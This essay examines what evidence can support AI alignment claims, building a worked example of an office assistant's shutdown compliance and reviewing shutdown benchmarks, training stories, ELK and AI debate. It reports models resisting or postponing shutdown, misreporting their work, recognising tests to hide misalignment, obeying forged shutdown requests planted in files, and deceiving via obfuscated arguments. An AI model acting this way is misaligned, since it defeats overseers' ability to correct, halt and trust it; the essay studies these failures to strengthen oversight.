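# What Evidence Should Support a Proposed Method of AI Alignment: Arguments, Axioms, Proofs and Stress Tests

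## Why a claim of robust alignment needs special evidence

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers or users intend. An alignment proposal is a method, design or training procedure meant to achieve this. Some proposals change how developers train a model, for example by rewarding it for the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Others limit what the model can do once it is running, or add a check on its work. Every proposal includes a claim about how the system will behave, and anyone who plans to rely on that claim needs to know what supports it.

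That is narrower than "solving the alignment problem". *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* counts the problem as solved only when people have built superintelligent agents of the dangerous kind, gained a good part of the benefits and avoided a bad AI takeover. A proposal can achieve far less and still be worth having.

Take an assistant that runs long jobs on a company's computers: it reads mail, edits files and places orders. Staff can send it an instruction to shut down. Its developers trained it on many conversations in which that instruction arrived partway through a job, and they rewarded it for stopping. They now say that it will always accept a shutdown instruction. (Researchers call the general property corrigibility: accepting correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge.)

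Suppose the developers sent the instruction 1,000 times in a copy of the office system, and the assistant stopped every time. They could then accurately report that it works in their tests. If they call it robust, they are also claiming that it will keep behaving as intended under new conditions, strong optimisation or deliberate attack. Any of these can take the assistant outside the range of the trials.

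New conditions are the mildest of them. The shutdown instruction might arrive in Portuguese, halfway through a bank transfer, or in a message that another AI agent has forwarded. Strong optimisation means that a process pushes hard towards a goal and adopts whatever serves it. If the developers keep training the assistant and reward it for finished jobs, every shutdown reduces its reward, so the training can strengthen any habit that keeps the instruction from arriving, such as muting notifications at the start of a job. In a deliberate attack, a person searches for words that make the assistant keep working, perhaps a forged notice that all of today's shutdown messages are fake.

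*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) includes such conditions in its definition of alignment. A system's objectives and behaviour must remain acceptably compatible with human values in the worst case, under attack and when circumstances shift. By that definition, an assistant that stops only in the copy of the office system was never aligned. A looser definition does little harm, as long as the person claiming alignment says which conditions the claim covers.

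### Four kinds of support

Developers and researchers offer four kinds of support for a claim like this one.

A conceptual argument uses ordinary language, without a formal proof or an experiment, to argue that a proposal will work or fail. For example, one could argue that the assistant gains nothing by resisting a shutdown instruction because nothing that happens after the instruction earns any reward. A critic can reply with another conceptual argument, that the assistant might still gain by preventing the instruction from reaching it.

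An axiom is a condition set at the start, from which results follow. It can be a requirement on the system, such as "The assistant never lowers the chance that a shutdown instruction gets through", or a supposed fact about the world, such as "Only staff can send the instruction". Defending an axiom means giving reasons to accept it.

A formal proof derives a stated conclusion from stated assumptions. Here it might show that, in a certain mathematical model of the office, any assistant that maximises a certain reward stops whenever it receives the instruction.

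In a stress test, testers try to make the system fail, rather than sampling ordinary use as in an ordinary test. They forge notices, interrupt payments, and give the assistant reasons to finish first.

| Kind of support | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual argument | It can identify a mechanism that would make the assistant accept shutdown, or one that would make it resist, before anyone builds it. | The trained assistant may lack the features on which the reasoning depends. |
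| Defended axioms | A good defence shows that the conditions capture what people want from a shutdown instruction and that they do not contradict one another. | An actual assistant may violate them. |
| Formal proof | The conclusion holds in every case that the assumptions cover, including cases nobody has tried. | The assistant on the company's computers may not meet the assumptions. |
| Stress test | The actual assistant fails in a definite way, or it withstands the particular attacks that the testers made. | The testers may have missed an attack that works, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. |

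A proof can cover an unlimited number of cases, but it applies only to a mathematical description of the assistant. A stress test examines the real assistant, but only in as many cases as the testers have time for. Researchers disagree about how to weigh the two largely because they differ on which limitation worries them more.

Models that recognize tests have become a pressing problem in practice. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell a test from real use. Such a model may understate its harmful capabilities or conceal its misalignment. An assistant that stops because it has noticed that it is working in a copy of the office system would pass all 1,000 trials.

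### Absence is harder to show than presence

Most evidence in machine learning concerns what a system can do. To show that a new model translates more accurately or solves harder problems, its developers test it on those tasks. Navaie, who surveyed alignment papers and devised a scheme for scoring them, argues that alignment researchers must instead show what a system will not do, even when someone tries to make it.

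The difference is partly one of logic. Write *X* for the set of situations the assistant could meet and *R(x)* for "the assistant resists shutdown in situation *x*". To show that the assistant is capable of resisting, a tester needs

∃*x* ∈ *X* : *R(x)*,

that is, one situation in which it does. The developers' claim is

∀*x* ∈ *X* : ¬*R(x)*,

that in every situation it does not. One counterexample refutes this, and no list of successes proves it unless the list exhausts *X*.

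Tests can never cover every input that a capable general-purpose system might receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible 20-word messages, and a billion tests would cover about one part in 10⁸⁵ of them. Nearly all of these messages are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, and the count leaves out everything else that varies, such as the system's current task and the files on the disk. Navaie acknowledges that because the inputs and outputs of such a system are effectively unlimited, no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance.

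The claim that a translation system is accurate covers sentences that nobody has tested, but it is a claim about a rate. If the test sentences resemble the ones that users will enter, a sample gives a fair estimate of the share that the system gets right, and a few bad translations do not refute the claim. By contrast, a single refusal would refute the claim that a system always accepts shutdown. The test instructions also may not resemble the ones the system later receives, because some of the people who send the shutdown instruction will want it to fail.

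Researchers can still treat the claim as a conjecture and try hard to break it. Navaie takes this stance from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory earns credit by surviving severe attempts to refute it and gains little from repeated confirmations. When a model scores 99.9% on a benchmark, a capability researcher looks at that score, while someone judging a safety claim wants to examine the other 0.1% because the claim was supposed to exclude those cases.

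### The worst case matters more than the average

The developers could instead claim only that the assistant accepts at least 99.9% of shutdown instructions, which is easier to check. But this rate describes only average performance. Navaie insists on a second difference between alignment research and ordinary evaluation, which is that alignment research has to bound the worst outcomes rather than report the average.

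An assistant that ignores fewer shutdown instructions can still do more damage. In an invented example, assistant A ignores 100 of every 100,000 shutdown instructions, always to finish the paragraph it is writing, and each lapse costs the company about $1. Assistant B ignores only 1 in 100,000, but it does so during a payment run, and the lapse costs $10 million.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
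| Instructions accepted | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| Cost of one failure | $1 | $10 million |
| Average cost per instruction | 0.001 × $1 = $0.001 | 0.00001 × $10 million = $100 |

Assistant B has a higher acceptance rate than assistant A because it fails a hundredth as often, but on average it does 100,000 times as much harm. A test of a thousand instructions drawn at random from ordinary use would miss B's failure about 99 times in 100, so its developers would probably see a perfect score.

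Losses like B's follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which rare extreme events make up much of the total. The average of a modest sample of such losses is misleading because the sample usually leaves out the event that dominates the true average. Averaging the costs themselves, as in the table, would correct the comparison, but only for someone who already knew about the payment run.

An adversary increases the risk further. The rate of 1 in 100,000 is accurate for ordinary use, where it reflects how often staff happen to send the instruction during a payment run. It doesn't apply to a thief who has discovered the weakness, because the thief will wait for a payment run before sending the instruction, and the assistant will then fail every time.

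Navaie treats the two differences as independent, so a study can do well on one and badly on the other. Testers might try 200 attacks on the assistant, of which 199 never work and one always does. They are right to look for the forbidden behaviour, but if they report an average attack success rate of 0.5%, they hide the attack that always works, which is the only result that matters. Another team might test the worst case, using the harshest conditions it can devise, but report only the conditions that the assistant survived.

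### Stricter evidence for greater harm

Navaie's principle of evidence-proportionality is that the evidence for a safety claim should become more stringent as the failures it might conceal become more severe and harder to reverse. A claim about an assistant that recommends films therefore needs less stringent evidence than a claim of robust alignment.

A simple calculation gives the reason for the part about severity. Let *B* be the benefit of putting the assistant to work, *H* the harm if the shutdown claim turns out to be false in a way that matters, and *p* the probability of that. On expected value alone, deployment makes sense only if

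*p* × *H* < *B*, or *p* < *B*/*H*.

If the benefit is $1 million and the possible harm is $10 million, the company needs grounds for putting *p* below 1 in 10. A few weeks of competent testing might provide them. If the possible harm is $10 billion, the company needs grounds for putting *p* below 1 in 10,000, even though the assistant and the claim about it are the same. The same few weeks of testing would fall far short of providing those grounds.

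The formula leaves out irreversibility. If the company can restore its files from a backup, the first failure costs money, but the developers learn what to repair. If nobody can undo the failure, they learn it too late. Evidence is also scarcest for the failures where it is most needed. Engineers in other fields learn a great deal by loading a part until it breaks, but Navaie points out that nobody can ethically test to failure where the failure would harm a whole civilisation.

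Designers of commercial aircraft work to a numerical target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Navaie cites this figure as an analogy but advises against adopting it, because alignment has no long record of comparable failures for computing a base rate, no settled list of the ways a system can fail, and no guarantee that next year's system will behave like this year's. The formula above shows which way the standard of evidence should move as *H* grows, but for the same reasons nobody can yet reliably estimate *p* for a capable model.

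Navaie proposes four tiers of evidence, rather than a number, based on how people use a claim. Early conceptual work needs only a label identifying it as conjecture, a list of its uncertainties and a disclosure of conflicts of interest. Empirical claims that steer other people's research need an analysis plan written beforehand, a full report that includes null results, and the materials for a replication. For claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure, Navaie wants independent replication or adversarial checking, a report from a red team (people whose job is to break the system) and an audit of the uncertainties. Claims that justify a deployment or a government decision must meet the full set of requirements. The claim "The assistant accepts shutdown" could fall into any of these tiers, because it may begin as a suggestion in a blog post and end as the reason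 a hospital installs the assistant.

The principle's weakness is that it does not specify how much evidence is enough. Navaie also writes that any non-zero rate of catastrophic failure is presumptively unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. Because no finite testing can be comprehensive, a strict reading of this would forbid the release of any powerful system. It makes more sense as a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Navaie draws a comparison with clinical trials, which cannot cover every patient but still give doctors far better grounds for their decisions than they would otherwise have. The aim is a record that outsiders can inspect and contest. Developers can organise it as a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

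### Decisions that turned on such evidence in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was not reliable enough to release safely (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model had performed worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

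That was the easier kind of decision to make on the evidence, because the tests had found the unwanted behaviour, which is enough to refute a claim that it is absent. If the tests had found nothing, OpenAI would have faced the harder question of how strongly that result supported the claim.

In November, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. In January, then, someone has to judge whether the methods are good enough for a model that does not yet exist, and tests on existing models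 can support that judgement only indirectly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

Developers also need evidence before they release a model. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that OpenAI has added safety requirements that could slow future launches, and that Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. If the developers of the shutdown assistant use it on their own servers first, they rely on their claim of alignment as soon as they start using it.

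## Stating the claim so that evidence can count against it

Suppose the developers of the office assistant announce that "the model will always defer to people". A week later, it finishes placing an order after a staff member tells it to stop. The developers could reply that it did defer, a minute late, or that the person had no authority to stop it, or that the office was running an older version. The announcement rules out none of these replies, so no result can count against the claim, and a thousand successful trials do little to support it.

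A falsifiable claim specifies the system, the property, the conditions of use, the adversary, the tolerable failure rate, and the observation that would refute it. Developers should decide all of these before they run the tests. The analysis plans that Navaie asks for serve this purpose, since they stop researchers from making the results look better afterwards.

### Rewriting the shutdown claim

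"The model" is already unclear, because the assistant is an agent, which means a language model inside a scaffold, the software that feeds it information and carries out its actions. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a bare model's answers are a poor guide to what an agent built on it will do. In their invented example, a model reads in a few sentences of a questionnaire that its developers will retire it tomorrow, and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in the same position would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about a new version. It would have to work out that it was about to be replaced, and it would have the tools to act. They concede that nobody has settled how well a model's answers predict an agent's behavior. Until someone does, the claim should name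 the version of the model along with its instructions and tools.

Changes to the scaffold can greatly affect how a model behaves. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models 63,000 times in total by cutting off recordings of AI agents doing programming work, inserting a shutdown request and recording how the model responded. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. On a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 never failed to comply when the signature check was available, but failed 23.0% of the time in earlier runs without it. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier runs were fewer and also left out a reminder, and one model did slightly better without the check. Still, a claim about how reliably Fable 5 complies with shutdown requests could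 be badly wrong if it doesn't mention the signature check.

Testing whether a model defers requires a rule for which responses count as deferring. Biyani and colleagues count postponing a stop as a failure, along with refusing to stop and carrying on with the task. In 18.5% of the failures they annotated in recorded developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, so a more lenient scorer would have reported a lower failure rate. In most failures on the two benchmarks, the model issued another command, which a scorer who counted only explicit refusals would have missed. The developers of the office assistant could define stopping as taking no further step in the job, apart from checking the signature.

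That definition covers only what happens after the shutdown instruction arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds a separate condition that the agent not prevent shutdown requests. The developers also need to state this condition separately or admit that their claim leaves it out.

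The word "always" leaves out both the conditions and the rate. Thorstad specifies the circumstances for shutdown behaviour because people may want different behaviour in different circumstances. Measured failure rates also vary with circumstances. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on software repairs and 11.7% on command-line tasks. On the command-line tasks, its failure rate fell from 21.6% when the request came in the first tenth of the recording to 2.9% when it came in the last tenth. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate on software repairs rose from 1.6% to 6.1% between the same points. The claim should therefore specify which jobs it covers and at what stage the instruction may arrive.

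Testing cannot establish that a model never fails, so the developers might settle on a rate of fewer than 1 failure in 100,000 instructions. That target is ambitious, because GPT-5.6-Sol, among the most compliant models that Biyani and colleagues tested, had a failure rate of 0.3% on the command-line tasks, or about 300 in 100,000.

### Describing the adversary

"People" includes some who will want the instruction to fail and others who will want to send it without permission. Security researchers describe them in a threat model, which typically sets out an adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a proposed defence is often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". If the developers never describe the attacker, they can dismiss every successful attack as unfair. If they promise safety against any attacker,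 a critic can refute the promise by imagining one who replaces the assistant's software.

The limits placed on an attacker have to be realistic. Researchers grade an attacker's knowledge from white-box, meaning full access to the model and its defences, down to no-box, meaning no knowledge and no direct access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that white-box testing became the most common choice because it allows the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately. A defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret gets out. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrated attacks on seven defences, recommends assuming at least that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can send it queries. It also warns against counting delay as protection.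 A defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

A claim about shutdown compliance that leaves out adversaries can make a weakness look like a strength. Biyani and colleagues hid 32 fake shutdown requests per model in files and query results that agents read during command-line tasks, and gave the agents no way to check the source. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the fake requests and Qwen for none. Without a signature check, Gemini had failed to comply with only 4.0% of genuine requests on the same benchmark, and Qwen with 47.5%. Gemini looks far better on compliance alone, but anyone who could edit one of its files could probably have halted it. Nobody tuned the forgeries to work, so a determined attacker might do better.

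For the office assistant, the developers could assume that the attacker is an outsider who knows the design and can put any text into an email or file, but does not have the signing key. This assumption leaves out a dishonest employee who has the key. The company may accept that gap if it knows about it.

### The finished claim and what would refute it

The announcement now reads:

> Once a correctly signed shutdown instruction reaches version 4.1 of the assistant, running with its released instructions, tools and signature checker, it takes no further step in the job except to check the signature. This claim covers email, file and ordering jobs in the company's office system, at any stage of the job, in English or Portuguese. In ordinary use, the assistant fails to stop for fewer than 1 in 100,000 such instructions. No text that an outsider without the signing key can put into an email or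 file makes it ignore a signed instruction, or obey an unsigned one, in more than 1 in 1,000 attempts.

One failure no longer refutes the claim about ordinary use, because the claim allows for rare failures. The developers could agree to withdraw it after five or more failures in 100,000 trials that resemble ordinary use. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, they would expect one failure, and five or more would turn up only about 0.4% of the time. (Supporting the rate takes many more trials than refuting it.)

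The claim about attacks needs its own threshold, because an attacker will reuse whatever works. A tester who finds a text that seems to defeat the assistant should try it on 1,000 fresh attempts, since a search through thousands of texts will turn up some that worked once by luck. Ten or more successes would refute the claim, because at a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing that many is about one in ten million.

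| Part of the claim | In the announcement | In the finished claim | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | "The model" | Version 4.1 with its instructions, tools and signature checker | Records showing that the company runs the version that the developers tested |
| Property | "Defer" | No further step in the job | A defence of the definition as an axiom, and logs showing that work stopped |
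| Conditions | None | Listed jobs, any stage, two languages | Trials drawn from real jobs, with varied timing and wording |
| Adversary | None | An outsider who knows the design but lacks the key | A stress test, and perhaps a formal proof about the signature checker |
| Failure rate | "Always" | 1 in 100,000 in ordinary use, 1 in 1,000 under attack | A very large number of trials, or a proof whose assumptions hold for the assistant |
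| Refuting observation | None | Five failures in 100,000 trials, or ten successes in 1,000 for one attack | A dated agreement on the thresholds and on who counts the failures |

### Training stories

The finished claim describes what the assistant will do but gives no reason to expect this. In 2021, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that anyone with a method for training a safe system should write a "training story", an account of what kind of model the training will produce and why. *Notes on "How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?"*, a reader's summary of Hubinger's post, divides the story into a training goal and a training rationale.

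The training goal describes the algorithm that the developers want the model to run and explains why any model running it would be safe and do the job well. According to the notes, requiring this of any such model sets a high bar. The training rationale explains why training would produce such a model. Part of it covers the constraints that every trained model must satisfy, such as fitting the training data. The rest covers what Hubinger calls nudges, the reasons to expect training to produce the intended model rather than another that satisfies the constraints equally well.

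Hubinger's example is an image classifier that recognises cats. The training goal is a model that uses the same visual cues as people, which is a claim about the model's internals that researchers can check. According to the notes, image classifiers have since turned out to use different cues from people, so the story was partly false, even if the classifier recognised cats well.

The developers of the office assistant might say, "We rewarded it for stopping, so it will stop." To turn this into a training story, they first have to describe the model they want. Perhaps they want a model that treats a signed instruction as the end of the job and gives no weight to unfinished work after that. But such a model might still mute its notifications before the instruction arrives, so the description also has to cover how it behaves before then.

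Next, the developers have to explain why training would produce the model they want instead of one that stops only in conversations resembling the training examples. Both models stop in every training conversation, so both earn the full reward. The developers have described a constraint, which rules out models that don't stop in training, but not a nudge, which would make training favor the intended model among those that remain. To get evidence about which model training produces, they could leave some kinds of shutdown instruction out of training and test the model on those later, or look for the difference inside the model.

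*A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories*, whose author calls it exploratory, applies the method to several published proposals. One would train AI in settings that reward cooperation and inspect it with tools that reveal its internal workings. The author found no description of an internal algorithm that would make the cooperation robust, so the rationale had no specific target. Another proposal, from Stuart Russell's group, has a clearer goal. It aims for an AI that is uncertain about what people want and therefore accepts correction and shutdown. According to the distillation, this seems to break down once the AI has an accurate enough picture of people. A team using the group's proposal would therefore know to repeat its shutdown tests as the model improves.

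Training stories do not apply to systems built without training, or to attempts to become confident in a model without an account of how it works inside. A developer who relies on tests and restricted access may reasonably see no need for one. The case for asking for one anyway is strongest when a claim goes beyond the conditions tested, because the developer then needs some reason to think the behaviour will persist.

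### Changing the claim after the result

A well-known shutdown experiment shows how easily people can confuse one property with another. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable of the thirteen models in the published study resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

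Google DeepMind's interpretability team then investigated the cause. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting shutdown once the team told it in the prompt that complying took priority, and that the same change worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, but did not rule out such a drive. A commenter objected that explicit instructions fix only one behaviour. The commenter was worried about the reasoning behind it, that a model can finish its task only if it keeps running, which applies to almost any task.

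The two sides were judging different claims. The tests showed that the claim that the model obeys a shutdown notice was false under the original instructions, but they barely tested the claim that the model has no drive to survive for its own sake. A developer who made the first claim and retreated to the second after seeing the result would be changing the claim to escape a failure. The developer could fairly report the failure, add the clearer instructions to the conditions of use, and test the new claim in new trials. Even with clearer instructions, the result depends on the model. Thorstad notes that Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time after Palisade's researchers told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

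People also tend to extend claims about present systems to future ones. Thorstad objects to treating Palisade's results as strong evidence that future AI would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The experiment involved no significant harm, it tested a single task, and after the clearer instructions most of the remaining resistance came from one model. The same objection applies to reassuring results. A perfect record for version 4.1 of the assistant is weak evidence about version 5, which may be more capable and have different tools. The developers can argue that their method will work on version 5 too, but that is a separate claim that they would have to test once version 5 exists.

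People sometimes disagree about what a proposal has to show. The philosopher Elliott Thornley holds that an agent should neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. Thorstad drops the part about causing it, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. Suppose the office assistant notices it has been paying forged invoices and asks staff to switch it off. It passes Thorstad's requirement and arguably fails Thornley's. More testing cannot settle which requirement is right, so the developers have to say which one they are using and defend it.

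### Narrow claims and broad ones

The finished claim is narrow. The company would much rather know whether staff can always stop the assistant before it does serious harm, and will probably base its decision on that. A narrow claim can be tested, and when it fails, the developers know what to repair. But readers tend to mistake a narrow result for a broad one, particularly when it has a broad name. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of TrustLLM, which calls itself a comprehensive study of trustworthiness, although parts of it ask models to choose between written options.

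The developers can state both claims and list the assumptions that connect them. Navaie similarly asks for a statement of what a result does and does not imply, and an account of the remaining risk that names plausible findings that would overturn the claim. Few papers do this. In a small pilot that Navaie coded alone, nine of the ten alignment papers discussed their limitations in substance, but in a separate audit of eight papers, scores for a structured account of uncertainty were close to zero.

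Inferring the broad claim about the office assistant from the narrow one requires at least three assumptions: the assistant does nothing to keep staff from sending the instruction, the signing key stays secret, and staff notice trouble before the money is gone. The shutdown trials test none of these assumptions, so the company should not read 1 in 100,000 as the chance that its staff will fail to stop the assistant in time.

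## Testing a conceptual argument, and what it cannot establish

For now, the assumption that the office assistant does nothing to keep staff from sending the shutdown instruction rests on argument. A critic can test that argument by trying to describe a situation in which the developers train the assistant exactly as they propose and it interferes anyway.

### Builder and breaker

In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes alternating between thinking of a way to train an AI and trying to tell a plausible story in which that training produces a system that deceives people and resists correction. If he finds such a story, he drops or changes the method. The story can be unlikely, as long as it doesn't contradict itself or anything known about the world.

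He has practical reasons for being so strict. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than finding out how neural networks will behave, and a method meant to work everywhere has to work in simple imaginary cases too. ARC also worries that a method suited to human-level AI could break soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, present the work as a game between a builder and a breaker. In their example an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. One plan might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that footage correctly, the AI must in some sense "know" about the tampering. The builder has to find a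 way of training it to report what it knows, and a round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions, on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened.
2. The breaker describes a test case, in which the AI and the people use different internal models of the world.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in this case. It translates what the AI knows into human terms.
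4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. It works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer.
5. The builder can ask for more detail and argue that the breaker's case makes no sense.

Both reporters give the same answers on the simple scenes, so training does not favor the honest one. The builder loses this round and must change the proposal. The builder might have a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the footage truthfully. The breaker replies that the bad reporter could learn to reason as well as the best possible human observer and would still miss tampering that relies on physics no human knows. The builder might then suggest that AI assistants teach people that physics. But ordinary training might discover useful facts with far less computation than it takes to discover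 them in a form people can understand, so people would again lack facts that the AI uses.

Christiano and colleagues also require the breaker to describe a case where the model's answer is plainly wrong, and where the model understands the question and knows that its answer is wrong. Sometimes the breaker's story fails. Christiano once imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms, then noticed that the AI would have to simulate its own computer, which is impossible. He repaired the story by giving the AI a coarser model that people would still find alien, and this restored the objection to the training method.

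### What a failed search is worth

One counterexample refutes the claim that a proposal works whatever the model learns, but it doesn't show that the proposal will fail on the next model anyone trains. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to propose strategies for the vault problem, says that the cases that had defeated every strategy so far "may or may not come up in practice". A proposal that fails in such a case could still be useful to a developer who makes a narrower claim for it.

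If the breaker finds nothing, the proposal gains some credit, but there is a limit to how much. Suppose a critic starts out 60% sure that a proposal has a hidden flaw. Half of that probability belongs to flaws that a reviewer of the usual kind would notice one time in five. The other half belongs to flaws that no such reviewer would think of. Ten reviewers look independently and find nothing. The chance that all ten would miss a noticeable flaw is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so the probability that the proposal is flawed becomes

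(0.30 + 0.30 × 0.11) / (0.30 + 0.30 × 0.11 + 0.40) ≈ 45%.

A thousand more reviewers of the same kind would lower the risk only to 43%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from flaws they cannot see. A reviewer with a different background would help more, and so would an experiment that could go wrong in ways nobody had imagined.

Christiano does not expect to prove that his method is safe. At best, he writes, there will be convincing arguments, and people will have looked for a plausible failure story for some years without finding one. Even then, experiments could reveal failures that nobody anticipated.

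People can also be slow to accept a counterexample they already have. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is good enough to make him look for a new method. Shah recalled an early objection to iterated amplification, a scheme that builds up hard judgements from many small human ones. The objection was that it was unclear how people who know only one language could use the scheme to translate. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves otherwise. But he also remembered discussing the translation case in about 2016, and said that until mid-2017 he had thought the scheme might work without many big changes.

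### Debate and its analogy

AI debate has been through several rounds of proposal and counterexample since 2018, and researchers can now test parts of it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The method depends on the central claim that, in such a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, the systems do best by being honest, and people can supervise answers they could not have checked alone.

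To show how much a weak judge might gain, Irving and colleagues used an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Replace the person with a fast algorithm *H* that says whether a statement is true. ("Fast" means that its running time grows only as a fixed power of the length of its input.) Working alone on a question *q*, the judge can settle whatever *H(q)* settles. If an AI called Alice may offer a piece of evidence *x*, the judge can settle questions of the form

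∃*x* : *H(q, x)*.

Now let a second AI, Bob, reply with *y*. Alice wins if she has a statement that survives every reply:

∃*x* ∀*y* : *H(q, x, y)*.

Each further turn adds another quantifier. When the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

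Their example is counting primes. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,500 primes below one million, which is two too many. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. At least one of these numbers is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and after about 20 splits she is making a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime.

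Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only" and said it is an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a particular setting. The analogy also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of the range contains Alice's error, and the obvious way to find out is to count the primes himself. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that the original framework assumes an honest debater who can run a simulation for an exponential number of steps, which no real debater can do.

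### Obfuscated arguments

In experiments with human debaters that Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, dishonest debaters exploited this gap by making arguments that everyone knew were flawed, though nobody could say where. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain the trick with an example that they credit to Barnes. Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can quickly learn from a standard test that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice sorts the possible factors into ten groups and claims that none contains an actual factor. Bob knows that she is lying about at least one group, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody has a practical way to do that.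 If he guesses, he will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

The developers of the office assistant would face the same difficulty if they used debate to supervise it. Suppose the assistant rewrites the mail system's 10,000 lines of settings and a second AI reviews the work. The reviewer can tell that something is wrong because shutdown messages now arrive late on average, but it cannot find the line responsible. The assistant defends every line it is asked about, and the judge sides with the assistant.

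This is a counterexample to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because Alice can produce her argument easily but Bob would have to do an impossible amount of work to refute it.

### A repair and the assumption it needs

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, for a change to a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. Their own protocol keeps debates short by changing Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each part instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a part and say whether his estimate is too high or too low.

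Take ten parts, of which exactly one is false, and suppose neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the argument as a whole fails and that each part is 90% likely to be true. In a simplified round, Alice picks a part, says "too low", and receives the truth (1 or 0) minus Bob's estimate. Her expected reward is

0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.

Saying "too high" would also earn her nothing on average, so she gains nothing by hiding the flaw from both Bob and herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, Bob can find estimates whose errors Alice cannot exploit, using computation comparable to hers. The general method needs far more computation as the number of parts grows, so they assume that Alice divides each claim into a small, fixed number of parts.

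The protocol also has to let an honest Alice win, and for that they need two assumptions. Alice must be able to answer every part of her own argument correctly, and the argument must be stable. An argument is stable to degree ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of changing its answer,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

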